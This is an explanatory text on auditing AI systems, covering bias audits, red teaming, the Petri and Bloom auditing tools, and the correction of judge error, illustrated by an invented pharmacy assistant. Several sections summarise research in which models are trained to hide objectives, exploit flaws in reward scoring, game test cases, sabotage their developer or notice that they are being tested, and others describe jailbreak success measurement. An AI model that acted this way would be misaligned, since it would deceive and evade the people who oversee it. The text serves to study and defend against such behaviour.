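An average failure rate can hide that a system treats some people worse than others. In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor asks the same question twice, changing only a name, a dialect or another attribute. If the answers differ consistently, the changed detail is the cause.

An auditor has to ask each version of a query many times to estimate its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to that exact query shows a given behaviour. Suppose a model rates a borrower as medium risk 70 per cent of the time and high risk 30 per cent of the time, whatever the borrower's name. If the auditor asks only once with each of two names, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, even though the name has no effect on the ratings.

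Collecting only one answer per question is less of a problem when the auditor wants just an average over many randomly drawn conversations, because chance differences tend to even out. But the average can't distinguish a system that always fails on 1 per cent of questions from one that fails 1 per cent of the time on every question. The company could list the questions that always fail and fix them, but it can't make such a list if every question fails occasionally. In that case, a customer who asks ten questions has nearly a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer.

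Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, ran a small audit of recommendations. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, to name the best music album ever, first without describing the user and then after stating the user's gender, age or nationality. They collected 50 answers to each version of the question at each of three temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are).

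At the lowest temperature, the model chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90 per cent of the time and *Abbey Road* the other 10 per cent when it knew nothing about the user. For American users, *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell to 36 per cent and *Abbey Road* rose to 64. The total variation distance measures the size of such a change by adding up the absolute differences and halving the result:

(|0.36 − 0.90| + |0.64 − 0.10|) / 2 = 0.54

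A distance of 0 means the two sets of answers have identical proportions, and 1 means they have no answer in common. The distance was 0.10 for women and 0.02 for men. The result for women comes from five answers out of 50 and could be chance, though the shift went in the same direction at all three temperatures. The result for Americans comes from 27 answers and is much harder to dismiss as chance.

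Garcia-Lorite and Merino call any difference in answers between conditions a bias, and reserve "discrimination" for a difference that produces an unfavourable outcome for a particular group. Naming a different album, for example, harms nobody, so an auditor has to look at what changed as well as how much. How the auditor supplies personal details also matters. The model named several albums when the researchers put a Nigerian user's nationality in a separate message before the question, but always named the same one when they put both in one message. A paired audit should therefore supply personal details in the same way as the real product.

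Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, wrote questions about patients' risk of heart disease and varied the patients' details. A new name shouldn't change the advice, but a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk category should. An audit should include both kinds of change, because a model that gave every patient the same advice would pass a test that varied only names.

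### The impact ratio and New York's hiring law

When a system selects people, auditors often summarise differences between groups with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a hiring tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although a ratio that low doesn't establish whether an employer has broken the law.

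New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses this number. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring or promotion needs an independent audit no more than a year old. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

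Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether one that publishes nothing is breaking it. The city's enforcement hasn't resolved this uncertainty. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

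Even when published correctly, a ratio of selection rates from real applicants reflects both the tool's behaviour and differences between the applicants, which a paired-prompt audit would hold constant. The ratio is also unstable when groups are small. If a tool selects 6 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.875.

The impact ratio is a poor measure for rare harms. Suppose an AI pharmacy assistant gives dangerous advice to 2 in 10,000 Spanish speakers and 1 in 10,000 English speakers. If the auditor counts a safe answer as "selection", the impact ratio is 0.9998/0.9999, or almost 1, although Spanish speakers receive dangerous advice twice as often. The auditor should compare the failure rates directly.

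### Comparing whole sets of answers

Hiring decisions are easy to count, but advice is harder to compare because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare meanings statistically. They collect a set of answers to the original prompt and an equally large set to the altered one. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar any two answers are. The researchers then compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between those answers and the answers to the altered prompt. If the alteration had no effect, the two sets of similarities should differ only by chance.

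To judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle all the answers into two new sets and recalculate the gap, many times over. The p-value is:

(1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 9 of 999 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Shuffling requires no further answers from the model. An auditor who tests many alterations has to apply a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance.

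In one experiment, the team asked models a healthcare question and told them to play various roles. GPT-4's answers didn't change significantly when it played a doctor or a nurse, but they did when it played a comedian. Some smaller models changed their answers even for medical roles. The models are now old and the team describes its work as mainly conceptual, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

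The method has a serious weakness for auditing dosage advice, because an embedding may place sentences as similar as "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" close together. The test could therefore miss a tenfold overdose but detect a harmless change of tone. A significant result also shows only that the answers changed, not whether they got worse.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino avoid part of this problem by sorting answers into categories that matter for the decision. Their framework applies model-risk management, which banks use to check the mathematical models they rely on. They point out that the current US supervisory guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

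In the banking example, a borrower has an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. The prompt includes rules that put this borrower at medium risk, because debt payments take up 40 per cent of income. The researchers worded the request for a classification in five ways and ran each wording 100 times at every temperature. The share of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on the wording, and asking the model to review the figures sometimes raised that share. With one wording, the model sometimes began with "high risk" and corrected itself later in the answer. An auditor who recorded only the first label would count those answers as errors, although every answer to that wording ended with the correct classification.

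Once the answers are in categories, the auditor can give each one a cost and calculate the expected loss, which is the sum of each category's probability times its cost. For instance, suppose the pharmacy's auditor asks one dosage question 200 times. The assistant answers correctly 190 times, needlessly refers the customer to a pharmacist 8 times and gives dangerous advice twice. If a needless referral costs 1 unit and dangerous advice 500, the expected loss per answer is:

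0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.04

Suppose a new filter raises needless referrals to 40 in another 200 attempts, with no dangerous answers. The estimated loss falls to 0.2, although the assistant has become more annoying to use. The chain shouldn't conclude that the danger is gone, since a rare failure may easily not appear in 200 answers. The auditor also chose the weight for each kind of failure by judgement, and a different weight for dangerous advice would change the estimate from before the filter almost in proportion.

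The same calculation can measure how well a safeguard works. In the album experiment, the researchers treated *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the unwanted answer and told the model that the user disliked it. At the highest temperature, the album's share of answers fell from 82 per cent to 4 per cent, a reduction of 1 − 4/82, or about 95 per cent. The researchers tested only one small model on two simple tasks, so their results can't show how well safeguards work in a bank or a pharmacy, but an auditor could make the same comparison there with a real filter on and off.

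### The first count for the pharmacy assistant

In the invented case, the auditor draws 2,000 conversations at random from the logs. The judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) flags 24 of them for dangerous dosage advice, a raw failure rate of 1.2 per cent.

The rate of flagged conversations is 120 times the chain's limit of 1 in 10,000, at which we'd expect only 0.2 dangerous conversations in the sample. But the auditor can't yet reject the chain's claim, because some of the flags may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would produce about 20 false flags.

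A sample of this size couldn't have confirmed the claim either. If the true rate were five times the limit, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance that none of the 2,000 conversations contained dangerous advice (0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If only one customer in the month's million conversations asked about methotrexate, the auditor would have a 0.2 per cent chance of reading that conversation.

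## Searching for failures by red teaming

Red-teamers choose inputs that they expect to make the system fail, so in an afternoon they can find a failure that might not turn up in years of monthly samples. For example, they can ask about methotrexate themselves instead of waiting for a customer to mention it.

The success rate of a search depends on the searcher's skill, effort and method, so it can't serve as a failure rate for ordinary use. A pharmacist on the invented chain's red team might get dangerous dosage advice in 30 of 100 conversations, a colleague who knows less about medicines in 3, and a more persistent colleague in 60. Still, a single dangerous answer shows that the failure exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and consider it valuable even without a percentage. A search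 that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

### People who attack models

Red teaming began in military war games, where one team played the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan, and later spread to computer security. Ganguli and colleagues applied it to language models on a large scale in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They paid crowdworkers to talk models into harmful answers and published almost 39,000 of the attempts. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types of model in the study didn't.

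The large AI companies also use expert teams to attack their models before release. Expertise helps most when a failure is hard to recognise. A security specialist may know how to get past the pharmacy assistant's filter, but it takes a pharmacist to see that the dose it then gives would injure someone with weak kidneys. But research cited in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary users notice failures that experts overlook, especially ones that arise only in particular situations. At DEF CON, a hacker conference, more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies.

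For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through a space of prompts too large for anyone to cover. They cared about how many attacks succeeded, how much of the space they had explored and how much their prompts differed from one another. The other two treated it as classification, defining harmful content in advance and measuring how accurately they could detect it. An auditor needs some of both approaches, because a fixed definition lets them count findings but can exclude a harm that nobody foresaw.

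Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single messages, although participants stressed that red teaming should also cover longer exchanges. In the pharmacy, testing single messages would miss the danger that a customer might mention kidney disease in the first message and ask about a painkiller in the sixth, when the assistant no longer takes the disease into account. Fifteen of the people interviewed were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may test long conversations more often.

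### Attacks written by another model

Writing attacks by hand is slow, and inventing harmful requests can distress the people who do it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies.

That number shows how easily the method finds failures, but not how many separate problems the chatbot had. If developers reward the attacking model for each success, it tends to repeat whatever worked. Several of the practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warned that a large set of prompts can be redundant because many differ by only a few words.

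Park and colleagues note that automated attackers overlook harms specific to a field and may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. Suppose neither the attacking model nor the pharmacy assistant has learned that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly. The attacking model is then unlikely to generate a question about it, and if the same model also judges the answers, it won't flag a fatal dosing error. A pharmacist should at least write the list of drugs and dangers from which the attacking model generates its questions.

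### Agents that run the whole conversation

Newer tools automate more of the search. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which an auditor model sets up a situation and talks to the target, the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript.

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation and the behaviour to look for. For the pharmacy, a seed might describe a tired parent who asks about fever medicine and mentions only later that the baby was born early. The auditor model then writes the target's instructions and plays the parent in a conversation of many turns. If the target refuses or gives a safe answer, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try something else. It also makes up the responses of any tools the target uses, so the target doesn't act on real systems, unlike OpenAI's agents when they attacked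 Hugging Face.

Some early versions of the auditor model gave up after one refusal, and others badgered the target until it misbehaved. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor model sometimes asked whether any authorities ought to know. That question was a hint, so the test no longer measured whether the target would act unprompted. Anthropic rewrote the auditor model's instructions to reduce such mistakes but still describes the balance between pushing too little and too much as imperfect.

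The first published run used 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly responding to the story's narrative pattern. A test written to check whether models report real crimes would not have revealed this behavior.

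Petri's scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. If 10 out of 100 seeds give the target a realistic chance to deceive a user, and it does so in half of those, it deceives users in 5 per cent of all the conversations. With 40 such seeds, the rate would be 20 per cent for the same target. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

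Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and was designed to make the conversations more realistic so that fewer targets would recognise the test. Another model checks each of the auditor model's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Together, this check and more realistic seeds reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested, with a median reduction of 47.3 per cent. Anthropic worked on cases where the target wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and has no firm evidence about awareness that a model doesn't write down.

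Realism can also make a search less productive. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the revised tests, and the transcripts point to a likely reason: some targets had missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which the researchers had buried among routine material. A lower score might therefore mean that the target behaved well or that it never noticed the opportunity, and researchers have to read the transcripts to tell which.

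Anthropic has since released a third version and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that no AI developer controls it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, lists more than 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns per conversation. The realism check is off by default, so auditors who report only that they ran Petri omit an important detail, which is whether they used the check.

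Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that addresses a different weakness: in ordinary Petri runs, the auditor model invents the target's instructions and tools. Dish instead tests the target inside a real coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, using that product's actual instructions and tools in an isolated environment. This is closer to the application audit that the pharmacy chain needs, but Dish supports only coding agents, so the chain's auditor would have to build the equivalent for a pharmacy.

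### From finding a behaviour to counting it

Once a search finds a worrying behaviour, the auditor will want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring this. The researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom works out what it would look like, writes many scenarios that might provoke it, plays them out with the target model and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

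Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. To check that Bloom could detect a behaviour, they gave ordinary Claude models secret instructions to act out ten quirks, one at a time. Bloom clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. For the tenth, self-promotion, the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

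The result still depended on which model ran the conversations. One quirk was to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. An auditor who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

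Bloom's elicitation rate is easier to interpret than a Petri score because every scenario targets the same behaviour. But a model creates those scenarios to provoke the behaviour; they don't come from customers. If the pharmacy assistant agreed with a simulated customer's wrong dose in 20 per cent of Bloom's conversations, the chain would still have to find out how often real customers suggest a wrong dose, and whether they do so in the same way.

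### Dividing the work between people and models

Park and colleagues built and tested a system for auditing shopping assistants in which models help with most of the steps but people make the decisions. One agent suggests attacks, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. The human auditor chooses what to send, decides whether the answer is a failure and submits the report. Seventy-one students, most with no red-teaming experience, each spent 12 minutes auditing a shopping assistant with this help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order.

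With help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse, while the other 35 found nothing with or without it.

Individual students also tried more kinds of attack with the agent's help, 3.3 on average compared with 2.5 without it. But the group had already tried every kind without help, so the agent mostly spread known ideas to more people. Its suggestions may also have influenced how students wrote their attacks, since six participants described copying the style of the suggestions or feeling constrained by them. A team could reduce this risk by having people write their own attacks before they see the agent's, although the study didn't test that order within a session.

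Help with judging was more worrying. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, while the study counted only 51 of the attacks as successful. Students still recorded the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of those 275 cases, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unedited. Some students said the agent caught problems they would have missed, and it may well have. But submitting a draft unedited is weak evidence that a person checked it, so an audit that claims human review should report how often the reviewers disagreed with the software.

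The four industry practitioners who examined the results wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered and whether an attack would still work after a fix. They also wanted to evaluate and maintain the auditing agents, which seems reasonable because the flagging agent appears to have raised many false alarms.

### Testing the auditors

Auditors of real models rarely learn what they missed. Researchers can get round this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

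In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. They then had four human teams investigate the model, and three found the aim. The team that failed could only question the model, while the others also had its internal parameters and training data. Because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't show how much the extra access mattered. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite another exercise in which questioning the models wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

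Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again. So Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

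Every version of the agent could chat with the target. Some could also use one of three techniques that bypass the usual conversation: writing the first words of the target's answer (prefilling), having the target write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text outside a chat. The improved versions of these techniques used a second model to write varied prompts for the agent. Other versions of the agent could read or alter the target's internal activity.

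| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had run | 30.9% |
| One of the three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The target writing the user's messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
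| Altering internal activity to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Internal access helped with some models and hurt with others. Averaged over five tools, it raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, it lowered the success rate by 3 or 4 percentage points. On the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

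These results don't show that auditors can do without internal access, because the agent often used its tools badly. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. When the agent altered the target's internal activity to promote honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In one case, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics pointed to the format of programming-contest problems. The target's planted behaviour was to write code that gave the expected answers to test cases without solving the problem, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it. A more capable agent, or a patient human, might have followed the clue.

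The distinction between outside and inside access is also less clear than it appears in the table. Prefilling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but Meridian Labs leaves it off by default in Petri because many of the most advanced models no longer allow it. An outside auditor may therefore need permission from the model's developer to use prefilling, which was one of the techniques that worked best.

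AuditBench is easier than a real audit because the agent knows that there is something to find and can make nine false accusations without losing a point. A real auditor also has to avoid condemning a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included benign models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs hadn't been taught to hide, and five models is a very small sample. An auditor who falsely accused half of all benign models would still clear both benign models one time in four.

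### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ranking systems or methods by attack success rate makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They compare the problem to a medical trial. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate, that doesn't show that the new drug is better.

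Their main example comes from a paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of getting harmful answers from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival. For each harmful request, their method collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. Software selected the most promising answer, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The rival method used 500 steps to refine an addition to the request but then collected only one answer.

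So many tries can turn a rare success into a near certainty. Suppose a request gets a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

With one try, the chance is still 1 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which method is better, because the number of tries alone could produce a gap that large. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the rival also gets 392 tries, using different versions of the request from its 500 steps.

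They also tested whether the settings themselves had made Llama 2 more vulnerable, by collecting 49 answers to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, where answers are most random, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to many others that had almost none before. That small chance hardly affects the average success rate for one try, but it often produces at least one success over 49 tries.

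Repeating a request unaltered can appear to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, and the best succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to one version of Llama 2, with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83 per cent. Different judges scored the two results, so the 5-point difference means little. Anyone who claims to have a new attack should at least show that it succeeds more often than repeating the original request.

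The goals matter as much as the number of tries. Some of the "harmful" requests in the same comparison were questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two. A model that answers all ten has a high attack success rate, but few of its answers may be harmful. Judges can also make different mistakes on different systems, which distorts a comparison even when the goals and the number of tries are identical.

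The percentages in this section are not comparable because they measure different things. The 14.2 per cent that Park and colleagues report is an average share of individual attacks. AuditBench counts an investigation as successful if one of ten guesses is right, and Bloom counts conversations that score 7 or more.

To find out whether release 3.3 of the invented chain's assistant resists attack better than release 3.2, the red team should use the same goals, number of tries, settings, access and rule for success on both. It should also run a new search for attacks on each release, because reusing only the attacks developed against 3.2 would favour 3.3.

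### Estimating what the search has missed

A red team never knows how many kinds of failure remain, but it can get some idea from how often its new findings repeat old ones. The search is nearly exhausted if almost all of them do, but there is probably a lot left to find if many are unlike anything before.

The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the pharmacy chain's red team has collected 200 dangerous answers and sorted them into types according to what went wrong. Twelve types have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is:

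types seen once ÷ total findings = 12/200 = 6%

This works because we can pick one of the 200 findings at random and treat it as the latest. Twelve of the findings are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 199, so the one we pick has a 6 per cent chance of being of a new type. If the team collects 50 more findings in the same way, about three should be of new types.

The estimate assumes that the search method stays the same and that each finding is an independent draw from what the method can find. If the team switches from English to Spanish, or from single questions to long conversations, the 6 per cent no longer applies. AuditBench includes models that defer to users even when the users are wrong. Agents that could only chat with these models identified them in 17 of 64 runs, while agents that could read Petri's summaries did so in 41. A team could find every failure that one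 method can find and still have many left to find with another, so each method needs its own estimate.

Copying breaks the assumption that findings are independent. If one red-teamer finds a successful attack and five colleagues try variations of it, the repeats increase the total without adding any types that appear once, so the estimate falls although the team has explored nothing new. The estimate also depends on how the auditor sorts the findings. Treating every drug as a separate type would produce more types that appear once than grouping drugs by the kind of mistake, so the auditor should fix the categories before counting.

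Six per cent is the share of future findings that would belong to undiscovered types. It could represent one fairly common type or fifty very rare ones, and any of them could be harmless or lethal. It also doesn't measure how often customers will run into them.

To learn that, the auditor has to search the logs. Suppose one of the 12 single findings was a mix-up between pounds and kilograms in a child's stored weight. The auditor searches a month's logs and finds 40 conversations in which the assistant used a stored weight to calculate a child's dose. A pharmacist checks them all and finds a dangerous dose in 36. The chain's limit is 100 dangerous conversations a month, so this one mistake uses up more than a third of it. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the 36.

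## Deciding which outputs count as failures

In the invented pharmacy case, the judge flagged 24 of 2,000 conversations for dangerous dosage advice. The auditor has to define this failure more exactly before anyone can check the flags. Suppose a customer with kidney disease asks how much ibuprofen to take, doesn't mention the disease and gets the standard adult dose. One pharmacist might call the answer dangerous because the assistant should have asked about other illnesses, while another might call it correct given what the customer said.

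The auditor could write this definition:

A conversation counts as a failure if the assistant states or agrees to a dose, dosing interval or length of treatment that the chain's drug reference warns against for the customer, given the details in the conversation or the stored profile.

Under this definition, the ibuprofen answer passes unless the disease is in the customer's profile. The auditor also needs rules for cases the definition leaves open. For example, a wrong dose might still count as a failure if the assistant adds "check with your pharmacist", because many customers won't check. It might also count if the assistant corrects it two messages later, because the customer may already have left. The auditor would count needless refusals separately. Other auditors could reasonably choose different rules, but two people applying the same rules should usually get the same result.

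The lack of such rulings helps explain why Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy among the ten "harmful" political requests. Many of the requests began with "can you", so a model could answer yes without producing anything forbidden. When one request asked for campaign materials suited to various demographic groups, Llama 3 replied with an offer to help and a request for details, apparently for a marketing campaign. The policy banned campaign materials aimed at specific demographics, but also "facilitating" political campaigning, which might cover even general advice. A judge can't score such an answer consistently until someone decides whether an offer of help counts as a violation and how much advice amounts to facilitating.

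### Measuring agreement

To test a definition of failure, the auditor has two people score the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If each person flags 10 of 1,000 conversations but they never flag the same one, they still agree on 980, or 98 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

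kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flag 1 per cent of conversations at random would agree on 98.02 per cent of them (0.01² + 0.99²), so the two pharmacists have a kappa just below 0. If eight of their ten flags coincided, they would agree on 99.6 per cent of conversations and kappa would be about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Even experts with detailed guidance disagree about which outputs are failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides that define desired and undesired answers to users in mental distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, and they agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

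Some disagreement between raters comes from lapses of attention, which training and double-checking can reduce. But Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that an answer may also have more than one reasonable rating. If the form allows only "yes" or "no", two raters who both think an answer could go either way may tick different boxes and appear to disagree. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters choose every option they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe". If pharmacists call 10 of 100 answers dangerous and 20 "maybe", the auditor can report a failure rate of 10 per cent, or 30 per cent if the chain counts the "maybe" answers as failures.

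Forcing human raters to choose a single label can also lead an auditor to pick the wrong model as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of text. The usual method chooses the model that agrees most with the forced labels. That model performed 34 per cent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for ambiguity.

### The judge's two kinds of mistake

Once people can apply the definition, the auditor can check whether a cheaper judge applies it the same way. Simple rules often apply it differently. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a program that searched for set phrases labelled less than 1 per cent of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A model judge did much better, with a kappa of 0.86 against a person who labelled 185 answers without seeing the model's verdicts.

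A judge with a good kappa can still make many errors. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, compared its model judge with six people and reports a kappa of 0.71, close to the agreement among the people, but the judge disagreed with a person in 24 of 180 comparisons. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms, so the auditor also needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags.

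*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a safeguard for models that take audio input, gives enough detail to calculate both. People labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge said safe | Judge said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 271 | 43 |
| People said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge flagged 183 of the 186 actual failures, a sensitivity of 98.4 per cent, and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 other outputs, a false-positive rate of 13.7 per cent. All 43 false positives were refusals that went on to discuss the topic, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. The judge apparently flagged them because of their topic, even though they were refusals.

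The rate that a judge reports has two parts. It catches some of the real failures and wrongly flags some of the safe outputs:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If 1 per cent of answers were unsafe, a judge with the error rates from *SARSteer* would on average flag about 14.5 per cent of all answers (0.984 × 1% + 0.137 × 99%). About 93 per cent of those flags would be wrong.

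Chouldechova and colleagues use the same equation to show how a judge can make equally unsafe systems look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on each. Yet the expected measured rate is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second:

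0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The example is artificial, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published comparison in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent. At least one of the judges must have been badly wrong about Claude Haiku.

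### Correcting the pharmacy result

Solving the equation for the true rate gives:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, the pharmacy auditor gives the judge 500 conversations that pharmacists have already labelled. The judge catches 90 of 100 known failures and wrongly flags 2 of 400 safe conversations, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its false-positive rate 0.005. The measured rate of 1.2 per cent becomes:

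(0.012 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0078, or 0.78%

About 10 of the 24 flags are probably false, and the judge has probably missed one or two real failures. The corrected rate is still 78 times the chain's limit of 1 in 10,000.

But two mistakes are very little evidence about the false-positive rate. If the real rate were 1.2 per cent, the judge would be expected to make about five mistakes in 400 safe conversations, and it would make two or fewer about one time in seven. The corrected rate would then be (0.012 − 0.012) / (0.90 − 0.012), which is zero. The judge's false alarms would account for every flag, and the sample would contain no evidence of dangerous advice.

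A pharmacist could read the 24 flagged outputs to determine how many are real failures. This would be well worth an afternoon's work, but it wouldn't find the failures that the judge missed. Until someone reads the flagged outputs, the auditor can't treat 0.78 per cent as proof that the chain has exceeded its limit.

The judge would be even less useful for confirming that the assistant meets the limit. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 of a million pharmacy conversations were dangerous, a judge with the estimated error rates would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so more than 98 per cent of its flags would be false.

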